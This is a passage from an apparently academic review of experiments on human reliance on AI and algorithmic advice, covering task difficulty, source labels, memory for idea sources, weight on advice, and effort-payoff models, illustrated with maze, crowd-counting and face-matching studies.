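The "algorithm" group changed more answers and had fewer right at all three levels of difficulty. But Bogert and colleagues tested the gap at each level separately and do not report whether it widened as the puzzles got harder. In earlier experiments on counting crowds, Bogert and Schecter had found that the gap did widen with difficulty. For word puzzles, the evidence shows only that people preferred the algorithm at every level tested, and none of the puzzles were easy.

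The gap in accuracy has another problem. The researchers don't give the two groups' accuracy on first guesses, but their other counts are enough to work it out. With 18 puzzles each, the only way to divide 154 people that fits the published percentages is 86 in the "algorithm" group and 68 in the "crowd" group. Each puzzle has one right answer, so anyone who changed a right guess ended up wrong. Starting from the number of right final answers, one can therefore subtract the wrong guesses that people corrected and add back the right guesses that they abandoned. For the "algorithm" group, this gives 1,030 − 171 + 52 = 911 right first guesses. (The published counts disagree with one another by a single answer, which makes no difference to the result.)

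| | "Algorithm" group | "Crowd" group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,548 | 1,224 |
| First guess right | 911 (58.9%) | 892 (72.9%) |
| Right guess abandoned | 52 of 911 (5.7%) | 26 of 892 (2.9%) |
| Wrong guess changed | 431 of 637 (67.7%) | 200 of 332 (60.2%) |
| Wrong guess corrected | 171 of 637 (26.8%) | 109 of 332 (32.8%) |
| Final answer right | 1,030 (66.5%) | 975 (79.7%) |

The "algorithm" group was 14 points less accurate than the "crowd" group before it saw the advice on each puzzle, and 13 points less accurate afterward. Advice raised the "algorithm" group's accuracy by 7.7 points and the "crowd" group's by 6.8, so it is misleading to say that people did worse because they listened to an algorithm.

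If both groups had started with the same share of right guesses, the final accuracy gap would have been about 4 points instead of 13. Some gap would remain because the "algorithm" group corrected a smaller share of its wrong guesses and abandoned more right ones. The gap in changed answers would also shrink, from 13 points to 4 or 5, because people mostly change wrong guesses and the "algorithm" group had more of them.

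Bogert and colleagues' controls support the direction of both results. In a model that controlled for whether the first guess was right, how confident the person was, how long they took and how hard the puzzle was, the odds of changing an answer were still 1.92 times as high with advice from an "algorithm". In a similar model, the odds of a right final answer were 48% lower with that advice, and this result held with different sets of controls. Among people who changed a wrong first guess, 39.7% of the "algorithm" group and 54.5% of the "crowd" group ended up right. This last comparison is less convincing because the "crowd" group seems to have been better at these puzzles, and a better solver is more likely to notice that "hair" doesn't go with "rain".

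It is unclear why the groups started so far apart. Random assignment may have put stronger solvers in one group, or the later exclusions may have made the groups unequal. Or people who expected an algorithm's help may have put less effort into their first guess, which would be a real and worrying effect of the label. Giving everyone a few puzzles before mentioning advice would have shown whether the groups already differed.

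Even so, the table shows little overreliance. The advice was wrong half the time, yet people in the "algorithm" group gave up a right answer 52 times and corrected a wrong one 171 times. Their confidence is better evidence of overtrust, because wrong advice from the "algorithm" left people about as confident in their final answers as right advice from the "crowd" did.

The experiment also has stronger evidence of awareness than most. At the end, the researchers asked everyone where the advice had come from, and they excluded the 14 of 182 recruits who answered wrongly or couldn't remember. The remaining participants knew what they had been told about the source. It is less certain that they adopted the advice, because the researchers counted any changed answer as reliance. On a third of the puzzles, the advice was only an estimate of how likely the person's own guess was to be right, so there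 was no suggested word to adopt.

### Why a label raised uptake in one experiment and not in another

*Creative Momentum Transfer* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a brainstorming experiment that used an open-ended problem rather than a puzzle with one answer. In two rounds of five to seven minutes, 247 people wrote proposals for reducing plastic pollution in cities. Four of the five groups saw two or three ideas from GPT-4, either at the start or before the second round. Half of these people saw the ideas under the heading "AI-generated ideas", and the other half under "Ideas from others". The fifth group saw no ideas.

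The researchers measured the distance in meaning between each person's text and the AI's ideas, so a lower number means closer borrowing. The average distance was 0.61 when the ideas were labelled as AI, 0.73 when they appeared under the heading "Ideas from others", and 0.84 for people who saw no AI ideas. Seeing the ideas therefore brought people's text about twice as much closer to them with the AI label (0.23) as without it (0.11). People in the labelled groups also felt more influenced, rating the influence at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 without the label.

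This conflicts with the brainstorming experiment of Ashkinaze and colleagues, where labels made no difference overall but seemed to put off people who thought themselves uncreative. It also differs from what Bogert and colleagues expected, because earlier research had found the strongest aversion to algorithms in subjective and open-ended tasks.

The two experiments may conflict because they compared different things. In the brainstorming experiment, people without labels could only guess which ideas were the AI's. Fan and colleagues told the unlabelled groups, falsely, that the ideas came from other people, and Bogert and colleagues did much the same with their "crowd". Both found that people took more from a machine than from other people, a pattern called algorithm appreciation, but neither compared knowing the source with not knowing it.

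In the brainstorming list, people who were wary of AI could pick human ideas and people who liked AI could pick AI ideas, so their preferences would cancel out in the average. Fan and colleagues' participants had no human ideas to choose from. Their motives may also have differed. The brainstorming volunteers wanted to test their own creativity, whereas someone who has to write at least 50 words on waste policy may welcome GPT-4's knowledge.

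Another explanation, unrelated to AI, is that people may have read the labelled ideas more carefully because those had a bold heading and a distinctive icon, while the unlabelled ones had neither. One of the 12 interviewees said that seeing the label made them "both more curious and more critical". An icon of the same size beside "Ideas from others" would have ruled this explanation out.

The best explanation is that the groups had been told different things about the source, since this also accounts for the word puzzles, but no experiment has tested it directly. A direct test would need three versions of the same list of ideas, one attributed to an AI, one attributed to people and one with no source given.

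In Fan and colleagues' experiment, 64% of the people who saw "Ideas from others" suspected an AI when the researchers asked them afterwards. The averages don't fit the interpretation that most of this group knew the source anyway and that the true effect of knowing must therefore be larger than it appears. If suspecting an AI had the same effect as being told, the 64% would have averaged 0.61, like the labelled groups, and the other 36% would have needed to average about 0.94 to bring the overall figure to 0.73. That would put the 36% further from the AI's ideas than the people who never saw those ideas. Either the label did more than inform people of the source, or many of the 64% began to suspect an AI only when they were asked.

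Because everyone worked on the same problem, the experiment can't show whether labels matter more on hard tasks. It does suggest that general trust in AI is a poor guide to who benefits. People's trust, measured beforehand, made no significant difference to how AI ideas affected the quality of their proposals. But the more uses for a brick people had listed in a short creativity test, the more they gained from the AI's ideas.

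### When people forget where an idea came from

Fan and colleagues asked about the source within minutes. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, the delay was a week. Participants saw their sentences again, and for each one that they remembered working on, they said whether the underlying idea was their own or had come with AI support. These are the researchers' estimates of how often people were right about the idea:

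| Idea | Sentence about the idea | Source of the idea remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so 37.7% means that people were misled. When they had worked out an idea with the chatbot and then written the sentence themselves, they usually claimed the idea as their own. They probably judged by the sentence in front of them. Asked how they had decided, 58% mentioned the style of the writing, such as its tone or grammar. Style helps identify where an idea came from if the same source also wrote the sentence, but otherwise it misleads.

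On these mixed items, people were no more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work done entirely alone.

Some of the errors may not be failures of memory. The study counted an idea as made with AI if the person had produced it in a round with the chatbot. Someone who thought of an idea alone during such a round, and said so a week later, would have been marked wrong. Participants also switched between working alone and working with the chatbot over 40 ideas, which is more confusing than most real work. Fewer than 10% had guessed that there would be a memory test, so most had no reason to keep track of where their ideas came from.

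Whether someone sensibly delegated to an AI depends on what they knew when they adopted its idea. A person who asks a chatbot for ideas because they are stuck has made a deliberate choice, even if they forget it a week later. For other purposes, what they remember later matters. For example, a student who has to declare which parts of an essay came from an AI can forget and make a false declaration in good faith.

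Forgetting also affects how people judge their own reliance. Someone who remembers the chatbot's ideas as their own will underestimate how much they need it, and may never notice that they turn to it whenever work gets hard. People surveyed about how often they use AI ideas would tend to undercount the ones they rewrote in their own words. Zindulka and colleagues did not compare easy and hard problems, so it remains unknown whether people remember help better when they badly needed it.

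### What overreliance means without a right answer

When a task has no right answer, one test of overreliance is whether the person would have produced something better alone. To apply it, researchers need a way to judge quality and a fair estimate of what people would produce without the AI.

Two of these experiments come close to testing whether people were right to borrow. Roemmele had readers compare sentences written before and after the writers saw the examples. Fan and colleagues had three experts rate the proposals on a seven-point scale. The group without AI ideas averaged 4.94, and the group that saw labelled ideas from the start averaged 6.01. The AI's own ideas had been rated 5.3 for creativity before the experiment. These figures suggest that borrowing was sensible on average, but some people may still have dropped a better idea of their own, and the experts didn't judge how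 much of each proposal was the writer's own work.

Quality isn't the only standard for judging whether people rely too much on AI text. Welzel and Vincent suggest that adopting it becomes a concern in three situations: when people don't realise how much it has shaped their writing, when it defeats the purpose of the task, and when it misrepresents what they think. A student in Toker and Akgun's ChatGPT group might have handed in a better first assignment by pasting in ChatGPT's answer, but would still have relied on it too much, because the assignment was meant to teach the material. Pasting the same paragraph into an office memo might be sensible delegation. On this view, nobody can identify overreliance without knowing what the writer understood and what the writing was for.

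Similarity scores measure adoption, and they do even that imperfectly. Welzel and Vincent compared people's writing about a short story with an AI text in four ways:

| Measure | Without the AI text | With the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

People who had never seen the AI's text already scored 0.642 for similarity in meaning. Seeing it added only 0.034, which was not statistically significant. The differences in the other three measures were significant, though only just for shared words. Ashkinaze and colleagues relied entirely on similarity in meaning. If that measure responds weakly to borrowing, their experiment could have missed real differences between easy and hard prompts, or between labelled and unlabelled ideas.

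The similarity scores also don't match what people reported. In the analytical task, the AI offered a complete answer, and 15 people said they used it. In the creative task, it offered only an outline with a suggested focus, and 22 people said they used that. Yet the complete answer left clear traces in people's writing, while the outline raised similarity only in tone. The difference could be due to the task or the type of help, since both varied, but an outline gives a writer direction and little wording that could be detected later. Of the 37 people who used the AI's suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, and only 10 mentioned wording. Someone stuck on a hard prompt may want direction, which a similarity score would mostly miss.

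## Advice-taking experiments where there is a right answer

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure uptake directly, without similarity scores. If someone guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, reads that an algorithm counted 200, and changes the guess to 140, they have moved 40% of the way towards the advice. Psychologists used experiments like this to study advice from other people long before they used them to study AI.

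### Measuring how far people move

In the judge-advisor procedure, a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have said without help, so nobody has to estimate it from a separate group. Researchers then calculate the weight on advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

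In the example, the weight is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged it with their own answer, and 1 means they adopted it outright. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is ten points.

Like an average similarity score, an average weight can be the same whether a few people copy the advice or everyone moves slightly towards it. The formula also fails when the first answer already equals the advice, because it divides by the distance between them, which is then zero. Researchers drop those cases.

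How much weight advice deserves depends on how good the adviser is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two answers, but that people typically move only 30–35% of the way. More generally, suppose the judge's typical error is *s* and the adviser's is *a*, and that the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The weight that makes the final answer most accurate is then

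*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

If the judge and the adviser both typically miss by 10, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If a harder task makes both miss by 30, the best weight is still 0.5. If the judge misses by 30 while the adviser still misses by 10, it rises to 0.9. Greater difficulty therefore justifies following advice more closely only if it hurts the judge more than the adviser.

### Hard tasks and advice from other people

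The best-known result on difficulty comes from Gino and Moore (2007), who asked people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph, blurred the photograph to make the task harder, and offered another person's estimate as advice. They concluded that people rely too much on advice for hard tasks and too little for easy ones, whether they are given the advice or have to seek it out. A blurred photograph is as hard for the adviser to judge as for the person being advised, so people had no good reason to change how much they relied on the advice.

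In November 2024, Moore expressed doubt about this result in Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, one of a series of web pages on which Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint work. Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for both experiments, and says he never had access to the raw data. He also links to a replication that failed to confirm the results, and says he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. Later articles still cite the paper as evidence that people take more advice on hard tasks, so it is worth asking whether other evidence supports that claim.

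Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a task and then offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, and how much they took depended on the size of the gap in experience. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. If people respond to the gap between themselves and the adviser, they should take more advice on a hard task whenever they think the adviser copes with it better than they do.

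### Counting crowds with an algorithm or with other people

The largest test of how task difficulty affects reliance on a machine adviser is *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021). In three experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. One label credited the advice to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and the other presented it as the average of 5,000 people's guesses. Both labels were false. The researchers gave the same number under either label, and in the first two experiments it was always the correct count.

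Everyone judged five easy and five hard pictures, which showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy picture was a quarter of a hard one, enlarged to the same size, so the two differed mainly in the number of people shown. In the first experiment, people's first guesses on the hard pictures were less accurate, slower and less confident.

In that experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels. In the second, 514 new participants saw both, on five pictures each. The regression tables in Bogert (2021), *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, a doctoral dissertation that includes these experiments, make it possible to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the label:

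| Rise in weight on advice from easy to hard pictures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from "other people" | 13.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Advice from "an algorithm" | 16.9 points | 15.9 points |
| Extra rise with the algorithm label | 3.7 points | 3.9 points |

People followed the algorithm more on hard pictures, but more than three-quarters of that increase also appeared when they thought the advice came from other people. If someone first guesses 1,000 and then reads advice of 2,000, a hard picture moves their final answer about 132 closer to the advice than an easy one does when the advice is credited to other people, and another 37 closer when it is credited to an algorithm.

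People who follow an AI more closely on a hard task are mostly doing what they do with any advice, though the article's title understandably emphasises the 37, since the question is about AI. The finding also doesn't depend on Gino and Moore's data, because Bogert and colleagues found the same effect of difficulty in three large samples.

The extra few points for the algorithm are probably real. The p-value was about 0.03 in each experiment, which would not be convincing alone, but the three estimates are almost identical. Pooled, they give 3.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 5.6). Each experiment had about 500 people judging ten pictures each, which was barely enough to detect an effect of this size. If labels matter as little for creative ideas, the brainstorming experiment with five objects had almost no chance of detecting the effect.

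In both designs, the analysis allows for differences between participants but not between pictures, and there were only five pairs of pictures. Cropping the easy pictures from the hard ones helps with this weakness because it keeps the scene constant. Still, the results are better evidence of how other people would respond to these ten pictures than of how anyone would respond to other tasks.

The label also mattered on easy pictures, although Bogert and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that hard pictures account for the whole preference for the algorithm. They report a statistically insignificant effect of 2.7 points on easy pictures. However, in their model the effect of the label varies with the accuracy of the first guess, and 2.7 points is the estimate for the least accurate first guess. For a first guess of average accuracy, the same model gives about 5 points on easy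 pictures and 9 on hard ones. A preference for the algorithm that grows somewhat with difficulty fits both experiments better than one that appears only on hard pictures.

Participants probably knew which source the advice was supposed to come from. The source label was in bold, and in the first experiment the researchers excluded 21 people who failed a check on it. In the second, they excluded 67 who had either ignored the advice every time or copied it exactly every time. Several of them had emailed to explain that they took the instruction to "note the source of the advice" as a request to write the advice down, so their copying came from misreading the instruction rather than from complete trust in the adviser.

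People in these two experiments relied too little on both advisers, rather than too much, although the shortfall was smaller on hard pictures. The advice was perfect, so giving it more weight always improved their answers, yet they moved only about halfway towards it (0.49 and 0.53 on average). Participants couldn't know it was perfect, but they should still have given the average of 5,000 guesses much more than half the weight, unless the guessers shared a bias.

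### When half the advice was wrong

The third experiment is more informative about overreliance. For 456 new participants, half the advice was correct and half was 100% too high, so a picture of 200 people came with advice of 400. Each participant saw only one label, as in the first experiment.

On easy pictures, people could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave correct advice 11.4 points more weight than wrong advice when it was labeled as coming from other people, and 14.9 points more when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalize an algorithm more than a crowd for bad advice.

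The result for hard pictures is easy to misread. The article reports an interaction of −0.146 between the quality of advice and the difficulty of the picture, but describes it as an effect of bad advice and never says which way it goes. The researchers coded correct advice as 1 and wrong advice as 0, and hard pictures as 1 and easy ones as 0. The negative sign therefore means that correct advice *lost* 14.6 points of its advantage on hard pictures. This agrees with a hypothesis the researchers had registered beforehand, that bad advice would put people off more on easy questions than on hard ones. Adding up the coefficients gives these changes:

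| Label and quality of advice | Rise in weight from easy to hard pictures | Advantage of correct advice on easy pictures | Advantage of correct advice on hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other people", correct | 2.1 points | 11.4 points | −3.2 points |
| "Other people", wrong | 16.7 points | | |
| "Algorithm", correct | 5.8 points | 14.9 points | 0.3 points |
| "Algorithm", wrong | 20.4 points | | |

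On hard pictures, people gave correct and wrong advice roughly equal weight. Nearly all the extra weight they gave advice on harder pictures went to wrong advice. The statistical model holds constant how confident people were in their first guess, so these increases exclude any effect difficulty has by making people less sure. It also treats the label as adding the same 3.7 points to correct and wrong advice, an assumption nobody tested.

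The likely reason is that advice about hard pictures is hard to check. Anyone can see that a picture of 15 people doesn't show 30, and can count them if in doubt, but working out whether a packed stadium stand holds 2,000 people or 4,000 would take an hour. This change didn't require people to become more trusting, because they could no longer tell that the advice was wrong. The harsher punishment for algorithms also disappears on hard pictures for the same reason.

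This is the clearest sign in these experiments that difficulty can produce overreliance, though weights alone can't prove it. In an invented example, a picture shows 1,000 people and the advice is 2,000. Someone who first guesses 600 and gives the advice a weight of 0.4 ends up at 1,160. Someone who first guesses 1,000 and gives it the same weight ends up at 1,400. The same advice made the first person more accurate and the second less accurate. To count cases of overreliance, the researchers would need to compare the errors in people's first and final guesses, but their published analysis covers weight, confidence and time instead.

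People's confidence suggests some overtrust as well. Confidence rose more after correct advice than after wrong advice, by 6.5 percentage points on easy pictures but only 1.6 points on hard ones. In all three experiments, advice from an algorithm also raised confidence on hard pictures, relative to easy ones, by about 6 to 7 points more than advice from a crowd did.

### Two studies that found no effect or the opposite

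Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier studies conflict with their findings. In the first, by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, attributed to either an algorithm or other people. They gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. Afterwards they rated how difficult the estimate had been, and these ratings had no significant relationship with the weight they gave to either source.

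This hardly contradicts the crowd-counting result, because everyone saw the same photograph. People who rated the task as harder didn't follow the advice more closely, but they might have done so with a harder photograph. People also gave their ratings after seeing the advice, which may have changed how hard the task seemed. And with about 100 people per label, only a correlation of at least about 0.2 would have been statistically significant.

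Logg and colleagues found the same preference for the algorithm when people forecast the popularity of songs and when they guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. When participants could choose an adviser for the photograph before seeing any advice, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant. Making that choice is closer to deliberate adoption than what happens in most experiments, although they knew nothing about how good either adviser was.

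The second study found a small effect in the opposite direction. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) analysed an eight-month forecasting tournament in which volunteers predicted quantities such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. Some forecasters saw a statistical model's prediction and others did not. Those who saw it gave it an average weight of 0.14, compared with 0.86 for their own beliefs. On harder questions, they relied on their own beliefs slightly more, by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difficulty.

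Several features of the tournament could explain the difference. The forecasters never recorded a first answer, so the researchers inferred what they would have believed from the group that saw no machine predictions. A question also counted as hard if that group's forecasts turned out to be inaccurate. When an exchange rate jumps without warning, people and the machine are likely to miss it together, and under the formula for the best weight, people then have no reason to rely on the machine more. Participants judging a crowd picture, however, could reasonably expect software to keep counting when they no longer could. Because no forecaster received advice from other people, the tournament can't show whether difficulty affects the use of machine advice differently from the use of human advice.

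The evidence for a reversal is weak. The estimate is of borderline statistical significance, and another measure in the same analysis gives the opposite result. Forecasters gave the machine slightly more weight when their predictions were more spread out, which suggests that they were less certain. Abeliuk and colleagues also write in their discussion that people used the advice when the task was difficult, which contradicts the result in their table.

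Their results on skill are more useful because they suggest that being able to do a task doesn't make people dismiss machines. Skilled forecasters gave the model more than twice as much weight as less skilled ones (0.15 against 0.07), and they increased that weight more when the model was doing well compared with people.

### Doubting one's own answer

A hard task may lead people to follow advice because it makes them less sure of themselves. The crowd-counting data allow a rough test, since participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale before every piece of advice. In the first experiment, hard pictures lowered confidence by 0.58 of a point. Each point of lost confidence went with 8.8 points more weight on advice. Multiplying the two gives 5.1 points, which is exactly how much the effect of difficulty falls, from 13.2 to 8.1, when the model takes confidence into account. (Bogert's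 table attaches the 8.8 to the order of the pictures and a tiny figure to confidence, but the two rows are almost certainly swapped. The order was random, so it could not have produced that fall, and in the other two experiments confidence has the large figure.)

Lower confidence accounts for a little under 40% of the extra weight people gave to advice on hard pictures. The true share may be larger, because a four-point scale misses small changes in confidence. It could also be smaller, because the researchers did not manipulate confidence, and whatever lowered it may also have directly raised the weight people gave to advice.

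Doubt explains much less of the preference for the algorithm. When the pictures were hard, reliance on the algorithm rose 3.7 points more than reliance on the crowd, and adjusting for confidence reduced that difference only to 3.6 points. People gave the algorithm more weight than the crowd whether or not they were sure of their first guess. The researchers didn't test whether the same drop in confidence increased reliance more when the adviser was an algorithm, which would show directly whether people turn to machines in particular when they are in doubt.

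The adviser's apparent confidence could be part of the explanation. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched another person or an artificial agent make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and guessed how confident it was. The two agents' choices and response times followed the same rules, yet people thought the artificial one was more confident. This illusion depended on what people already believed about the agent's abilities, and it was weaker when the task was to categorise emotions. Someone struggling to count a crowd may assume that an algorithm can do it easily, which would be overtrust if the algorithm also does it poorly.

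Two other experiments found no link between self-confidence and reliance. In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who were less confident in their first estimate didn't give the advice significantly more weight. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) asked 177 people to estimate the ages of 24 faces, then showed them an average of earlier estimates without saying where it came from. People who said judging age was difficult gave this advice more weight, but their confidence ratings did not predict how much weight they gave it.

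The timing of the ratings may explain the disagreement. The crowd-counters rated their confidence for each of ten pictures. The people who judged ages gave a single rating after they had finished, and those who saw the photograph of the man made only one estimate. One rating per person mainly distinguishes people who are generally confident from those who aren't. Ten ratings can also show when the same person is less sure than usual, which is the kind of doubt a hard task creates. People in the brainstorming experiment also rated their creativity only in general.

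Phillips and colleagues also tried to measure difficulty by how far a person's first estimate was from the advice. When people estimated age, they gave more weight to advice that was further away. But when the same people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, which has no right answer, they gave distant advice less weight. Distance is a risky measure here because weight is calculated as how far a person moves towards the advice divided by that same distance. Someone who always moves three years towards the advice gets a weight of 0.75 when it is four years away and 0.3 when it is ten years away. This could produce some of the result for trustworthiness, but it can't explain the result for age, which goes the other way.

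### Asking for advice, and changing a first answer

In the experiments described so far, people saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. Outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to consult an AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 80 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, a task similar to checking a passport. In half the trials, people automatically saw the answer of an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the other half, they had to press a key to see it, and they did so only 26.5% of the time.

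People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask because they are unsure, and then follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. It is plausible that people ask because they are unsure, but the researchers inferred this uncertainty and didn't measure it. The claim that people then follow even wrong advice goes beyond the results, because the higher agreement came mainly from trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who had asked did not do significantly worse than people who saw the verdict automatically. There were probably only about 130 such trials across all participants, so the study could have missed a real increase in overreliance.

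Letting people ask for the AI's answer, rather than showing it automatically, neither helped nor hurt overall. People who hadn't asked did better than those shown the answer automatically when the AI was wrong, because nothing misled them, but worse when it was right. Some of the pairs where they missed correct advice must have looked easy but weren't, so people saw no reason to ask.

Asking for more information can also be a sign of distrust. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar it rated the two faces. They asked for the score in 12% of trials where the verdict was right and 20% where it was wrong, and they agreed with the AI less often after asking. It seems that people asked for an answer when they were stuck, but asked for the evidence when they doubted the answer. A study that only counted how often people consulted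 an AI would not distinguish between these two reasons.

In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues used a version of the judge-advisor procedure. In one condition, 86 people first decided alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, in which case they changed their minds 44% of the time. The published percentages imply that people switched in about 59% of cases when their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, and in 16% when their first choice was right and the AI was wrong. On Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, that is a relative AI reliance of 59% and a relative self-reliance of 84%.

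These people accepted correct advice far more often than the dermatologists who judged skin lesions (10%). Their accuracy rose from 88.3% on first choices to 93.2% on final ones. The AI's own accuracy was 92.5%, so they did slightly better by choosing when to follow it than they would have by always following it. A wrong first choice is a sign that a pair was hard for that person, and deferring to the AI on those pairs was usually right.

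One limitation of the procedure was that people got no second chance to answer when the AI's answer matched theirs. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake on their own.

Participants rated their confidence only after the second choice, so the experiment can't show whether the people who switched had been unsure beforehand. Afterwards, people who had rejected wrong advice were the most confident, while those who had correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who had just made a mistake.

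## Experiments on effort and payoff: is reliance a choice?

People may also follow an AI on a hard task because the alternative is too much work. Someone who could solve a problem in an hour may take the AI's answer to save the hour. Several researchers have turned this idea into a cost-benefit account of reliance, in which people compare the value of a right answer with the effort of getting one. On this account, someone may accept a wrong answer without overestimating the AI, because they would rather make an occasional mistake than do the work of avoiding it.

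### When it pays to accept an answer

A person who has an AI's answer in front of them can ignore it and do the task alone, check it, or accept it unchecked. Suppose they would be right with probability *p* alone, the AI is right with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *V* more than a wrong one, and doing the task takes effort worth *c*. Accepting is then worth *qV* and working alone is worth *pV* − *c*, so accepting is better than working alone if

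*q* > *p* − *c*/*V*.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *When Thinking Pays Off* and point out that it can favour accepting the AI's suggestion even when the person is more accurate than the AI. Effort lowers the accuracy required of the AI, and higher stakes raise it because *c*/*V* shrinks.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the option of checking. Suppose that a check takes effort *k* and catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, and that the person does the task alone after catching one. Checking is then better than accepting if

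*k* < (1 − *q*) × *d* × (*pV* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI has made an error, times the chance of catching it, times what the person gains by then doing the task. That gain is small on a hard task, because someone who knows the AI's answer is wrong would still struggle to find the right one.

The table shows invented cases in which the AI is right 80% of the time. All values are in cents, and a right answer is worth $1 except in the last row, where it is worth $5.

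| Task | Right alone | Effort alone | Effort to check | Errors caught | Value of working alone | Value of checking | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 5 | 5 | 80% | **90** | 89.4 | 80 |
| Hard, slow to check | 85% | 40 | 40 | 80% | 45 | 47.2 | **80** |
| Hard, quick to check | 85% | 40 | 2 | 95% | 45 | **86.6** | 80 |
| Hard, slow to check, $5 | 85% | 40 | 40 | 80% | 385 | **421.6** | 400 |

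On the easy task, the person should do the work themselves and would rarely end up with a wrong answer from the AI. On the hard task that is slow to check, they should accept everything the AI offers, including its errors, even though they are five points more accurate than the AI. Checking becomes the best option on the hard task if the answer is quick to check, like a completed sudoku, or if the check is slow but the prize is $5.

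The account therefore predicts that people accept more AI answers as a task gets harder only when checking gets harder too.

Accepting an AI's answer can be the better choice even when the AI's accuracy falls more than the person's as tasks get harder. In one version of the model by Huang and colleagues, the AI's accuracy drops from 100% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, while the worker's drops only to 50%. If the hardest task takes 8 units of effort and a right answer is worth 14, accepting is better whenever the AI's accuracy is above 0.5 − 8/14, which is less than zero. In this model, which doesn't allow workers to leave a task undone, the worker would therefore do better to accept an answer that is probably wrong than to do the task.

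### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start, while a simulated AI suggested an exit. Easy mazes had 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. In a pretest, all six testers solved every easy maze, but at least one failed on each medium or hard maze.

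In most of the studies, the AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the main task, and they never learned the AI's accuracy. The researchers wanted to vary effort and payoff without changing how much people trusted the AI. They defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25% if people guessed at random.

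| What the researchers varied | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the AI's path was highlighted | 340 | Without a path, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 50 times as high on medium mazes as on easy ones. On hard mazes, the path cut the odds by a factor of 5.7. |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340 (170 of them new) | The odds were about five times as high with written directions, on both medium and hard mazes. |
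| How obvious the path made the AI's error (hard mazes) | 286 (31 of them new) | With the most obvious version, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. |
| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze (hard mazes) | 114 | The odds were 2.5 times as high with the small bonus. |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. |

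These odds were converted from the published model estimates, which are evidently on a logarithmic scale. A large change in odds can mean a smaller change in the acceptance rate. If someone accepted half of the wrong suggestions without a path, dividing the odds by 5.7 would lower that rate to 15%.

The comparison between easy and medium mazes without a path is strong evidence that difficulty can raise overreliance. The same people judged both kinds of maze, and the odds of overreliance were about 13 times higher on medium mazes even at the low end of the 95% interval.

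### Why a drawn path helped on hard mazes

When the AI was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. On a hard maze, people could follow the path and spot the error in far less time than it would take to solve the maze, as in the third row of the invented table. On an easy maze, the path saved them little time because they could find the exit about as quickly on their own. Written directions ("left, up, right") were so tedious to follow that they worked no better than no explanation.

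In the third study, one version of the path turned blue after it crossed the wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions, 45 in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. They also didn't have to find the errors themselves, because the researchers knew where the errors were and marked them, whereas a real AI that could do that would have corrected its answer.

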